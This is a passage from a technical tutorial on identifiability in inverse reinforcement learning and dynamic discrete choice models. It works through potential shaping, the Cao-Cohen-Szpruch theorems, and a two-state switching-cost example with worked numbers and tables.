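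The two terms in c(s') cancel, and c(s) doesn't depend on a, so it comes out of the maximum. What remains is c(s) + V*(s), so V* + c solves the equation. The Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so this is the optimal value under R'. The same cancellation gives

Q'*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) + c(s)

The shift c(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels from the Boltzmann likelihood. Every choice therefore has the same probability under R' as under R, for any c and α.

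Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that two state-action rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policy with the same α differ only by potential shaping. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a matching theorem for a closely related demonstrator. Potential shaping has one free number c(s) per state, so with N states the demonstrations leave N directions in the space of rewards undetermined.

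### A demonstrator with a switching cost

The next example resembles the earlier two-state MDP but adds a cost for moving. The states are L and R, and the actions are "stay" and "switch", which always work as their names suggest. The discount factor γ is 0.5 and α is 1. The demonstrator receives 1 for each step that begins in R and 0 for each step that begins in L, and pays 0.4 whenever it switches. In the order L stay, L switch, R stay, R switch, its rewards are

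(0, −0.4, 1, 0.6)

As in the earlier MDP, staying in the rewarding state forever is worth 2, so V*(R) = 2. From L, switching is worth −0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, so V*(L) = 0.6. Staying in L for one more step is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the gap is 0.3 in favour of switching. From R, switching is worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the gap is 1.1 in favour of staying. The demonstrator switches from L with probability 0.574 and stays in R with probability 0.750.

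### No state-only reward fits

Suppose the observer uses the 2007 model and looks for a state-only reward. The gap in favour of switching in L is γ(V*(R) − V*(L)), because the immediate reward cancels. The gap in favour of staying in R is the same. Any state-only reward therefore makes the two gaps equal, so none can produce gaps of 0.3 and 1.1.

The observer can still fit a state-only reward. If the data contain equally many visits to each state, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of the better action is 0.662, the average of 0.574 and 0.750. This corresponds to a gap of log(0.662/0.338), or about 0.67. For such a reward in this MDP, the gap is half the difference between the two states' rewards, so the fit puts R's advantage over L at about 1.35, while the true advantage is 1.

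The error arises because the demonstrator has a second reason to value being in R, avoiding the 0.4 penalty for moving there. The difference between V*(R) and V*(L) is 1.4, and under the state-only model, almost all of it must come from a higher reward for being in R.

The estimate also depends on which states the observer sees. In one long run, the demonstrator spends about 70% of its time in R, where the gap is larger, so the best-fitting gap rises to 0.83 and R's estimated advantage to 1.67. A model that contained the true reward would approach the same gaps in both cases.

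The posterior alone does not reveal this problem. With a broad prior and 10,000 choices spread equally over the two states, the posterior for R's advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the true value of 1 lies about eight standard deviations from the centre. An observer who compared the state-only model with the true reward would see the problem after enough choices. On average, each choice adds 0.017 to the log-likelihood of the true reward relative to the state-only model, giving a likelihood ratio of about 6 after 100 choices and tens of millions after 1,000.

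### A different reward with the same behaviour

A state-action reward can match both gaps, but so can many others. Take c(L) = 0 and c(R) = 2. The shaping terms are 0 for staying in L, −0.5 × 2 = −1 for switching from L, 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 for staying in R, and 2 for switching from R. Adding them to the true rewards gives

(0, −1.4, 2, 2.6)

Now V*(R) is 4 and V*(L) is still 0.6. In L, switching is worth −1.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 and staying is worth 0.3. In R, staying is worth 4 and switching is worth 2.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.9. The gaps between the two actions are again 0.3 in L and 1.1 in R, so an agent with this reward would behave exactly like the demonstrator and make the same mistakes.

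The two rewards can lead to different optimal actions when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so staying in R is better under the true reward, by 1 to 0.6, while leaving is better under the shaped reward, by 2.6 to 2. Leaving R is the better choice under the shaped reward whenever γ is below 3/13, or about 0.23, but it is never the better choice under the true reward.

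A change in the environment can cause the same problem. Suppose γ stays at 0.5 but the switch stops working in R, so that both actions keep the agent there. Both actions now lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter, and an agent with the shaped reward would press the broken switch forever.

Tests in the original environment can't detect this problem. For example, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis took the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much value it lost under the true reward, in the same environment that produced the demonstrations. The shaped reward would get a perfect score on that test.

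One response is to go back to state-only rewards, which permit much less shaping. In this example, the shaping terms for staying and switching agree in both states only if c(L) = c(R), so shaping can change a state-only reward only by a constant. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) cites a theorem of this kind in support of state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues proved in 2017 that a reward is "disentangled from dynamics", meaning roughly that it stays valid when the transitions change, if and only if it depends on the state alone. That is a good reason to prefer state-only rewards when the demonstrator's own reward has that form, but here the demonstrator's reward includes a penalty for switching. Under the state-only fit, switching from L is better at every positive γ, because R has the higher reward and switching has no penalty. With the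 true penalty of 0.4, switching is better only if γ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

### What the prior decides

Now give the observer the state-action model, with a prior that draws each of the four rewards independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². With unlimited demonstrations in both states, the observer learns the two gaps exactly. The rewards that remain possible are the true reward plus any shaping. With a for c(L) and b for c(R), they are

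(0.5a, −0.4 + a − 0.5b, 1 + 0.5b, 0.6 − 0.5a + b)

All of these rewards have the same likelihood, so the prior alone settles how the posterior spreads over them. (The gaps are linear in the rewards near this plane, so conditioning on them simply restricts the Gaussian to the plane.) The prior density falls as the sum of the four squared rewards grows, and the posterior centres on the point where that sum is smallest. Setting its derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

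1.5a − b = 0.7 and 1.5b − a = −1.3

The solution is a = −0.2 and b = −1, which puts the centre of the posterior at (−0.1, −0.1, 0.5, −0.3). The result doesn't depend on σ.

| Reward | L stay | L switch | R stay | R switch | Gap at L | Gap at R | Switching cost at L | Switching cost at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best state-only fit, with R(L) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
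| Shaped with c = (0, 2) | 0 | −1.4 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Centre of the posterior | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

At the centre of the posterior, the penalty for switching is 0 in L and 0.8 in R, whereas the demonstrator's true penalty is 0.4 in each. The totals match because the penalty lowers the gap at L and raises the gap at R, while the difference in future value contributes equally to both. Subtracting the gap at L from the gap at R therefore gives the sum of the two penalties, 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The demonstrations determine this sum but not how it divides between the states.

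The prior divides the 0.8 badly between the two costs because it favours rewards close to zero, which reduces the estimated benefit of being in R. If the demonstrator has less to gain by switching, their mild preference for leaving L is compatible only with a smaller cost in L, so the cost in R has to make up the rest.

A uniform prior on each reward between −1 and 1 gives mean switching costs of about 0.02 and 0.78, so the problem isn't specific to the Gaussian prior. Neither prior encodes the assumption that the switching cost is about the same in both states. An observer who assumed equal costs would divide the 0.8 correctly without more data.

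The mistake can lead to the wrong action outside the original problem. At γ = 0.2, an agent that adopted the central reward would switch from L because that reward includes no penalty for switching, but under the true reward it should stay.

In more familiar problems, data eventually outweigh a poor prior. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through the standard case of estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. The posterior mean is a weighted average in which the prior mean has weight 1/τ², where τ² is the prior variance, and the average of n observations has weight n. If τ² is 1, the prior mean has 1/101 of the total weight after 100 observations. In the two-state example, the likelihood is constant along the shaping directions, so more observations do not reduce the prior's influence there.

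*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) states the general rule. Let β be the part of the unknowns that the data can determine, and let γ (here not the discount factor) be the rest. Then the posterior distribution of γ given β equals its prior distribution given β. Data can still change beliefs about γ indirectly if the prior links γ to β, as the assumption of equal switching costs does. Under the independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, however, the component of the reward along the shaping directions is independent of the component at right angles to them. The likelihood depends only on the component at right angles, so observing choices never changes the observer's beliefs about the shaping component.

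The same paper points out that a proper prior always gives a well-defined posterior, which MCMC can sample even when the data leave some of the unknowns undetermined. A sampler will therefore run normally on this problem. An observer who looks only at the posterior mean will see four definite numbers, but the spread shows how uncertain the rewards remain. The posterior standard deviation of the switching cost in L is 0.45σ, compared with 1.41σ under the prior. With σ = 1, the 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88. It contains the true cost of 0.4 but leaves open whether the demonstrator dislikes or enjoys switching, and further demonstrations in this environment would not narrow it.

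## Which rewards fit a fully known policy: the theorems of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch

In the two-state example, many different rewards fitted the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so the choice between them depended on the prior. Cao and colleagues worked out the extent of this ambiguity in general. They assume the observer already knows the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state, and describe all the rewards that could have produced it. An observer can estimate the policy as accurately as it likes by watching for long enough and counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

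### A demonstrator that values randomness

Their demonstrator isn't quite the one from the 2007 model. It maximises its discounted rewards plus a bonus, which is λ times the entropy of its policy in each state it visits. The entropy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it chooses uniformly at random. The best policy for this agent satisfies three equations:

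Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The third equation has the same form as the Boltzmann likelihood with α = 1/λ, but the Q-values are different. The Boltzmann demonstrator uses Q*, so it plans as if it will make no more mistakes after the current action, even though it will keep making them. The entropy-maximising agent accounts for the random choices it will make later and the bonuses they will earn.

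The difference is modest in the two-state example. With λ = 1, the value of being in R instead of L falls from 1.4 to 1.11. About 0.18 of the drop comes from the agent expecting its own imperfect choices. The other 0.11 comes from the entropy bonus, which is larger in L because the agent's choices there are closer to even. The agent switches from L with probability 0.538 and stays in R with probability 0.722, compared with 0.574 and 0.750 for the Boltzmann demonstrator.

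### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues' first theorem applies to any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

For a given policy π and value function v, the reward is unique. The policy equation gives Q(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s), and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q(s,a) gives R(s,a).

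The harder part is to show that an agent with this reward really has the value v and not some other value V. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the reward into the equation for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')|s,a])

At the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at most exp(γ max g), so max g can't exceed γ max g. Since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. The same reasoning at the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, and V = v.

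Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| unknowns. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| unknowns free, one for each state. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknowns and the policy supplies 300 numbers, so 100 unknowns remain free.

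The terms v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] are potential shaping, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. This wouldn't be true if the demonstrator always took the best action, because raising that action's reward wouldn't change the behaviour.

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward is equally well off in every state, so it has no reason to plan ahead. Any policy, however far-sighted it looks, can therefore be explained as the behavior of an agent that considers only immediate reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume this explanation.

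The Boltzmann demonstrator leaves the same number of directions free. Its log-probabilities are also Q-values divided by λ, minus a number that depends only on the state, so the policy again determines the Q-values up to one number per state. Repeating the derivation with V* in place of V gives

R(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π_max(s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

where π_max(s) is the probability of the likeliest action in s. Skalse and colleagues proved that the two demonstrators leave exactly the same ambiguity. The same result appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), alongside the larger ambiguity of a demonstrator who never makes mistakes.

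Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator leaves the same ambiguity as assuming an entropy-maximiser, but the inferred rewards generally differ. Suppose an observer knows that both switching costs in the example are 0.4 and that staying in L has a reward of 0. From the Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour, it would correctly infer a reward of 1 for staying in R. If it mistook the demonstrator for an entropy-maximiser, it would infer 1.27.

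Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the theorem depends on the entropy bonus. They consider one state with two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the worse action 12% of the time, which determines the difference between the rewards. If a penalty on the squared probabilities replaces the bonus, the agent never takes the worse action, so lowering that action's reward would not change the policy. Safety constraints have a similar effect. If a rule limits the better action to 75% of choices and the agent is already at the limit, raising that action's reward does not change the policy.

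Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous state spaces. They then pick one reward from the set by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it, and bound the error in estimating that reward from a single long run. They say that this is a convention for choosing one reward and doesn't remove the ambiguity. Using the Gaussian prior in the two-state example also amounted to least squares, with equal weights, which put the whole switching cost in R.

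### Adding a second environment or discount factor

If the same demonstrator acts again with a different discount factor or different transitions, the future part of each action gap changes but the immediate part doesn't, so the observer may be able to separate the two.

In the two-state example, let r be the reward for staying in R and c_L the cost of switching from L, with a reward of 0 for staying in L. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, the gap in favour of switching from L is

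γr − (1 − γ)c_L

At γ = 0.5 this gives 0.3, which many pairs of r and c_L would produce. At γ = 0 the gap is −c_L, so an observer who also sees the demonstrator there finds a gap of −0.4. The two gaps together give c_L = 0.4 and r = 1. The two switching costs add up to 0.8, so the cost in R is also 0.4.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem gives a general condition for this to work. They call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

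w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')|s,a] for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The symbols with tildes belong to the second environment. Each side is a potential shaping term, so the condition means that no shaping works in both environments except adding a constant. If a reward fits both policies, it is then unique up to that constant. The proof equates the two formulas for R that the first theorem provides and solves the resulting linear equations for the two value functions. There are |S||A| equations and only 2|S| unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied effects.

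Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test a computer can run. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix with 2|S| columns and proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With 18 states, five actions and randomly generated transitions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials.

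Cao and colleagues tested the idea with 10 states and five actions, giving the algorithm the exact policies so there was no sampling error. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, the algorithm matched the behaviour almost perfectly from six random starting points but didn't recover the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant every time, apart from small numerical errors.

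Even when the test is passed, small errors in the gaps can make the estimate poor. Suppose the second discount factor in the two-state example is 0.45 instead of 0. The gaps are then 0.3 and 0.23, so c_L = 9 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.23 = 0.4. This is still exact, but errors of 0.01 in opposite directions would change it by 0.19. Cao and colleagues remark that stability depends on the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the equations, which measures how strongly the equations can magnify errors. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the added constant. The ratio is about 4 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0, and about 49 for 0.5 and 0.45.

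A known deadline can make the reward function identifiable, as a second discount factor can. On its last step, an agent with no final payoff cares only about the immediate reward, just as it would at γ = 0. One step earlier, it cares about two rewards. If the reward function doesn't change over time, the changes in the policy as the deadline approaches can identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this, generalising a result by Kim and colleagues for deterministic environments. The two-state example meets these conditions with only two steps.

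### When a state-only reward fits

Cao and colleagues also determine when a reward on states alone could explain a policy. Such a reward cancels from every action gap, so for some fixed action a₀, there must be a function v that satisfies

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀]) for all s and a

This requirement is hard to meet because one number per state has to account for |A| − 1 preferences in each state. The two-state example doesn't meet it because its two gaps are unequal. If no v works, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

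If a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. If some other function has this property, the observer can add it to the value function without affecting any choice.

For deterministic environments, the condition becomes a property of the graph of possible moves. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues call the environment "reward-decomposable" if all its states are linked.

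In an example with three states, A, B and C, the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. B and C are linked because the agent can reach both from A. A isn't linked to either, because the only way to reach A is from B, and B leads nowhere else. With γ = 0.5, an observer could add 1 to the reward of B and subtract 2 from the reward of A. Every visit to B is followed by a visit to A, where the discounted loss of 0.5 × 2 cancels the gain. The agent's choices therefore stay the same.

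If the agent can also stay in B, it can reach both A and B from B, which links all three states and makes the environment reward-decomposable. The trick no longer works because an agent could stay in B and collect the extra reward without the offsetting loss in A.

Fu and colleagues had published a similar result in 2018, calling the property "decomposable". Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier conditions don't state precisely how the available actions matter and are too weak on some readings. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead from any state to any other, all the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so an observer learns nothing about its reward. The corrected result therefore requires either deterministic transitions or, in each state, as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

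The same condition determines whether two discount factors are enough to identify a state-action reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the environments to be value-distinguishing as well as to have different discount factors, although the paper's abstract suggests that any two distinct discount factors are enough. Rolland and colleagues proved that environments differing only in their discount factor are value-distinguishing exactly when a single policy would identify a state-only reward, assuming one exists.

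In the original three-state graph, an observer can miss a change in the reward even after seeing the policies for two discount factors. Suppose the change adds 4.5 to the reward for going from A to B, 4 for going from A to C, −3 for leaving B and 0.5 for leaving C. At both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, it raises the values of the two actions in A by the same amount, so the observer can't detect it from those policies. At γ = 0, it would raise the value of going to B by 0.5 more than the value of going to C.

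### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

The remaining ambiguity matters when the discount factor or the environment changes, as in the two-state example. Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of econometric models. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can fail.

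An observer may want all the rewards that fit the demonstrator to give the same optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities close to the original and any safety limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in their 2023 paper that this holds if and only if the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to a constant. A single policy never does so when there is more than one state and the state-action reward is unrestricted, but it can if the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few suitable features.

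Often the observer only needs to predict behaviour in a particular new environment, which is less demanding than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the same behaviour in the new one. They checked this in a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent can't influence the wind, so enjoying a north wind wouldn't change its behaviour under any wind pattern. No number of demonstrators can reveal such a preference, but the observer can predict behaviour without knowing it. Four demonstrators, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict the best policy for any other distribution.

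They found the same pattern in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where random productivity shocks replace the wind. Two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the observer could still predict behaviour in a third environment. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the data identified it exactly, including the constant.

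Asking the demonstrator to compare short pieces of behaviour can also help identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues studied such comparisons with Boltzmann noise in the answers. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition. For instance, comparing one step with doing nothing reveals that step's reward without any future value mixed in.

### How much data it takes

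All these results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the rank test can be of little use when the observer doesn't know them exactly. In their example, the demonstrator gets a reward in only one of two states. Its actions have no effect in the first environment. In the second, they change the transition probabilities by a small amount β, in one state only. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But the negative of the true reward fits the demonstrator's policy perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, so a limited number of demonstrations can't rule it out. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in the rewarding state, an agent with the negated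 reward would try to leave.

They propose measuring how different two environments are by the angle between their sets of shaping terms, leaving out the constants that the sets always share. The rank test checks only whether this angle is zero. If the angle is large enough, a reward that nearly fits both demonstrators also works nearly as well as the true one under any transition probabilities.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) worked out how quickly the error shrinks for an entropy-maximising demonstrator with a deadline and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In the directions that the data can identify, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, and no method can improve on this rate in deterministic environments. The directions that the data can't identify don't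 depend on the true reward, so an observer can work them out before collecting any demonstrations.

An observer who can choose the environments can use this knowledge. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first watch the demonstrator in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly choose the environment that should reveal most about the directions in which the estimate is least certain. The loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments falls roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. In other environments, some error can remain no matter how much data is collected. In experiments, their method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward.

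### What happens to the posterior

These theorems predict how a Bayesian posterior behaves as the data grow, if the observer has the right model of the demonstrator, knows λ, keeps seeing choices in every state, and has a prior density that is continuous and positive everywhere.

With state-action rewards and one environment, the posterior gathers around the set of rewards in Cao and colleagues' first theorem. This set is flat and has |S| dimensions. The posterior's width across it shrinks as 1/√n. Along it, the posterior density becomes proportional to the prior density of

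λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

viewed as a function of v. (For a Boltzmann demonstrator, π(a|s)/π_max(s) replaces π(a|s).) In other words, the observer ends up with a distribution over value functions that comes entirely from the prior. After 10,000 visits to L in the two-state example, the standard deviation of the gap there is about 0.02, but the uncertainty about how the switching cost divides between the states remains.

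The entropy-maximising model also has a computational advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 results imply that its log-likelihood is concave when there is a deadline and the transitions are deterministic. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior then has a single peak, so a sampler can't get stuck on the wrong one. A single peak isn't guaranteed with the likelihood based on Q*, or with the entropy-maximising model when the transitions are random.

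With two value-distinguishing environments, the posterior shrinks to a line of rewards that differ only by a constant, and the prior affects only the position along that line. How fast it shrinks depends on how different the environments are. In the two-state example, estimating the switching cost equally well takes roughly a hundred times as many demonstrations with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.45 as with 0.5 and 0.

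With a prior that allows only state rewards, the posterior again shrinks to a line if some state reward can explain the policy and the environment is reward-decomposable. If one can explain it but some states aren't linked, the prior still determines how the reward is divided between the unlinked groups. If none can, the posterior narrows around the closest-fitting state rewards, as in the two-state example.

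An observer who is unsure can give both kinds of reward some prior probability. If a state-only reward explains the policy in the two-state example, the odds in its favour grow only as √n, because the larger model fits equally well and is penalised only for its one extra parameter. If the demonstrator has the switching cost, the odds against a state-only reward grow exponentially.

Behaviour in a new environment can be predicted with certainty even when the reward remains uncertain. If the observed environments meet Rolland and colleagues' condition for the new one, every reward left in the posterior leads to the same behaviour there. Otherwise the prediction still depends on the prior. In the two-state example, the limiting posterior under the Gaussian prior is symmetric around a switching cost of zero in L. An observer with unlimited demonstrations at γ = 0.5 would therefore still give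 "stay" and "switch" equal odds of being the demonstrator's best action in L at γ = 0.

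## Fixing the reward of one action: the method of dynamic discrete choice

Economists have estimated rewards from choices since the 1980s with dynamic discrete choice models. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces the work to papers by Wolpin (1984), Pakes (1986) and Rust (1987). These models usually let the payoff depend on the action, because economists often want to estimate the cost of an action such as entering a market or changing jobs. Economists therefore face the same |S| free directions as anyone inferring state-action rewards. To address this, they usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state.

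Rust studied a maintenance superintendent who decides each period whether to replace a bus engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine incurs a running cost that rises with mileage, while replacing it costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero.

### Noise that the agent can see

In these models the payoff of action a in state s is R(s,a) + ε_a, where ε_a is a random shock. The agent sees the shocks before choosing, but the observer never does. For instance, a mechanic may hear an engine knocking, which the mileage records don't show. The agent picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε_a, so a choice that looks like a mistake to the observer was the best one given the shocks.

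The softmax rule follows if the shocks are independent and have an extreme-value distribution, under which the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write Q_a for Q(s,a) and S for the sum of exp(Q_b) over all actions b. The total Q_a + ε_a has density e^(Q_a−x) exp(−e^(Q_a−x)) at x, and each other total is below x with probability exp(−e^(Q_b−x)). Multiplying these together gives the density for action a winning with a total of x:

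e^(Q_a−x) exp(−S e^(−x))

Integrating over x gives exp(Q_a)/S, which is the Boltzmann rule with α = 1. Dividing the shocks by α gives the general rule.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the future values also match those of the entropy-maximising demonstrator that Cao and colleagues studied. With α = 1 and shocks that average zero, the expected shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, is −log π(a|s). This is larger for unlikely actions because the agent takes them only when their shocks are large. Averaging −log π(a|s) over the actions gives the entropy of the policy, so the entropy bonus is the average shock of the chosen action.

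The two models predict the same behaviour but imply different ways to help the agent. A machine that always took the action with the highest Q-value on the agent's behalf would help an agent who makes errors but harm one who has private reasons.

### Why one known action is enough

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what cannot be learned from choice data alone. In their two-period model, the observer has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's present and future preferences for one reference action. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data.

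Potential shaping gives a short proof for an infinite horizon. Let T₀ be the matrix of transition probabilities for the reference action, r₀ its true rewards and g the rewards the observer assumes for it. Shaping by c changes the reference rewards by (I − γT₀)c, so the observer needs a c that satisfies

(I − γT₀)c = g − r₀

This has exactly one solution if I − γT₀ is invertible. If (I − γT₀)c = 0, then c = γT₀c. Each entry of T₀c is an average of entries of c, so its absolute value is at most the largest absolute value in c. That largest value is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero. So c = 0 is the only solution, and I − γT₀, being square, is invertible. The |S| assumed values therefore remove all |S| free directions, whatever those values are, but the resulting reward is the true one only if g = r₀.

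Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the rewards of any other action a as

R_a = A_a g + b_a, with A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT₀)^(−1)

The observer can compute b_a from the choice probabilities and transitions. The matrix A_a shows how an error in the reference values affects the rewards inferred for the other actions.

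Other restrictions can also identify the reward if they supply |S| independent equations. Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that the running cost at zero mileage is zero. The first assumption supplies |S| − 1 equations, and the second supplies the last. Kang describes the replacement cost as a known part of Rust's model, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues treat it as identified from the data under these restrictions.

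### The two-state example with "stay" set to zero

In the example with states L and R, suppose the observer sets the reward for staying to 0 in both states. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, the values then satisfy

V(s) = g(s) + (1/α) log(π_max(s)/π(a₀|s)) + γE[V(s')|s,a₀]

where a₀ is the reference action and π_max(s) is the probability of the likeliest action. (For the economists' agent, −(1/α) log π(a₀|s) replaces the middle term.) The equation is linear because only one action appears in it.

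In L, switching beats staying by 0.3, so V(L) = 0.3 + 0.5V(L) and V(L) = 0.6. In R, staying is the likeliest action, so V(R) = 0.5V(R) and V(R) = 0. Switching from L must then be worth 0.6 in total. Since nothing follows in R, the whole 0.6 is immediate reward. Switching from R must be worth −1.1, of which 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 comes from the future, leaving an immediate reward of −1.4. The inferred reward is

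(0, 0.6, 0, −1.4)

The inferred reward reproduces the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. The true reward for each step of staying in R is 1, but the observer has assumed it is 0. The inferred reward instead adds 1 to the true switching reward of −0.4 for entering R, and subtracts 2 from it for leaving R.

The recovered reward depends on the convention used. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) replaces the reference action with a reference policy and fixes the average reward under that policy in each state. The proof above still works if T₀ is the transition matrix of the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform and the average reward is fixed at zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

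| Convention | L stay | L switch | R stay | R switch | Switching cost at L | Switching cost at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Stay" set to 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| "Switch" set to 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Rewards sum to 0 in each state | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

With "stay" as the reference action, the formula of Kalouptsidi and colleagues becomes

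reward for switching from L = 0.6 + 2g(L) − g(R)

reward for switching from R = −1.4 − g(L) + 2g(R)

Putting in the true values, g(L) = 0 and g(R) = 1, gives −0.4 and 0.6, as it should. Adding the same constant to both g(L) and g(R) adds it to every reward, which is harmless. So an observer can safely set the reference reward to zero if its true value is the same in every state, but here it differs between L and R.

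### Which predictions survive a wrong reference value

Economists usually estimate these models to predict the effect of a policy, such as a subsidy or a tax. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which of these predictions depend on the reference values.

A prediction still holds if the policy changes the rewards by amounts that the researcher can specify in advance. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, adding the same amounts to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still lead to the same behaviour. The prediction also holds if the policy removes an action from the agent's choices, provided the states and the remaining transitions stay the same.

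Predictions generally fail when a policy changes rewards by a percentage, gives one group the payoffs of another, or alters the transitions. If only the transitions or the discount factor change, every A_a must stay the same for behaviour to be predictable regardless of the reference values.

The next table shows four changes to the two-state example, with α = 1. Each cell gives the probability of switching from L, then the probability of staying in R.

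| Change | True reward | "Stay" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.574, 0.750 | 0.574, 0.750 |
| A toll of 0.5 on every switch | 0.512, 0.864 | 0.512, 0.864 |
| Switching costs halved | 0.599, 0.690 | 0.537, 0.634 |
| Discount factor reduced to 0 | 0.401, 0.599 | 0.646, 0.802 |
| Switch no longer works in R | 0.574, 0.599 | 0.574, 0.802 |

Halving the switching costs makes the demonstrator more likely to switch from L, but the inferred reward predicts that switching becomes less likely. The inferred switching cost in L is −0.6, which is a bonus for switching, so halving it makes switching less attractive.

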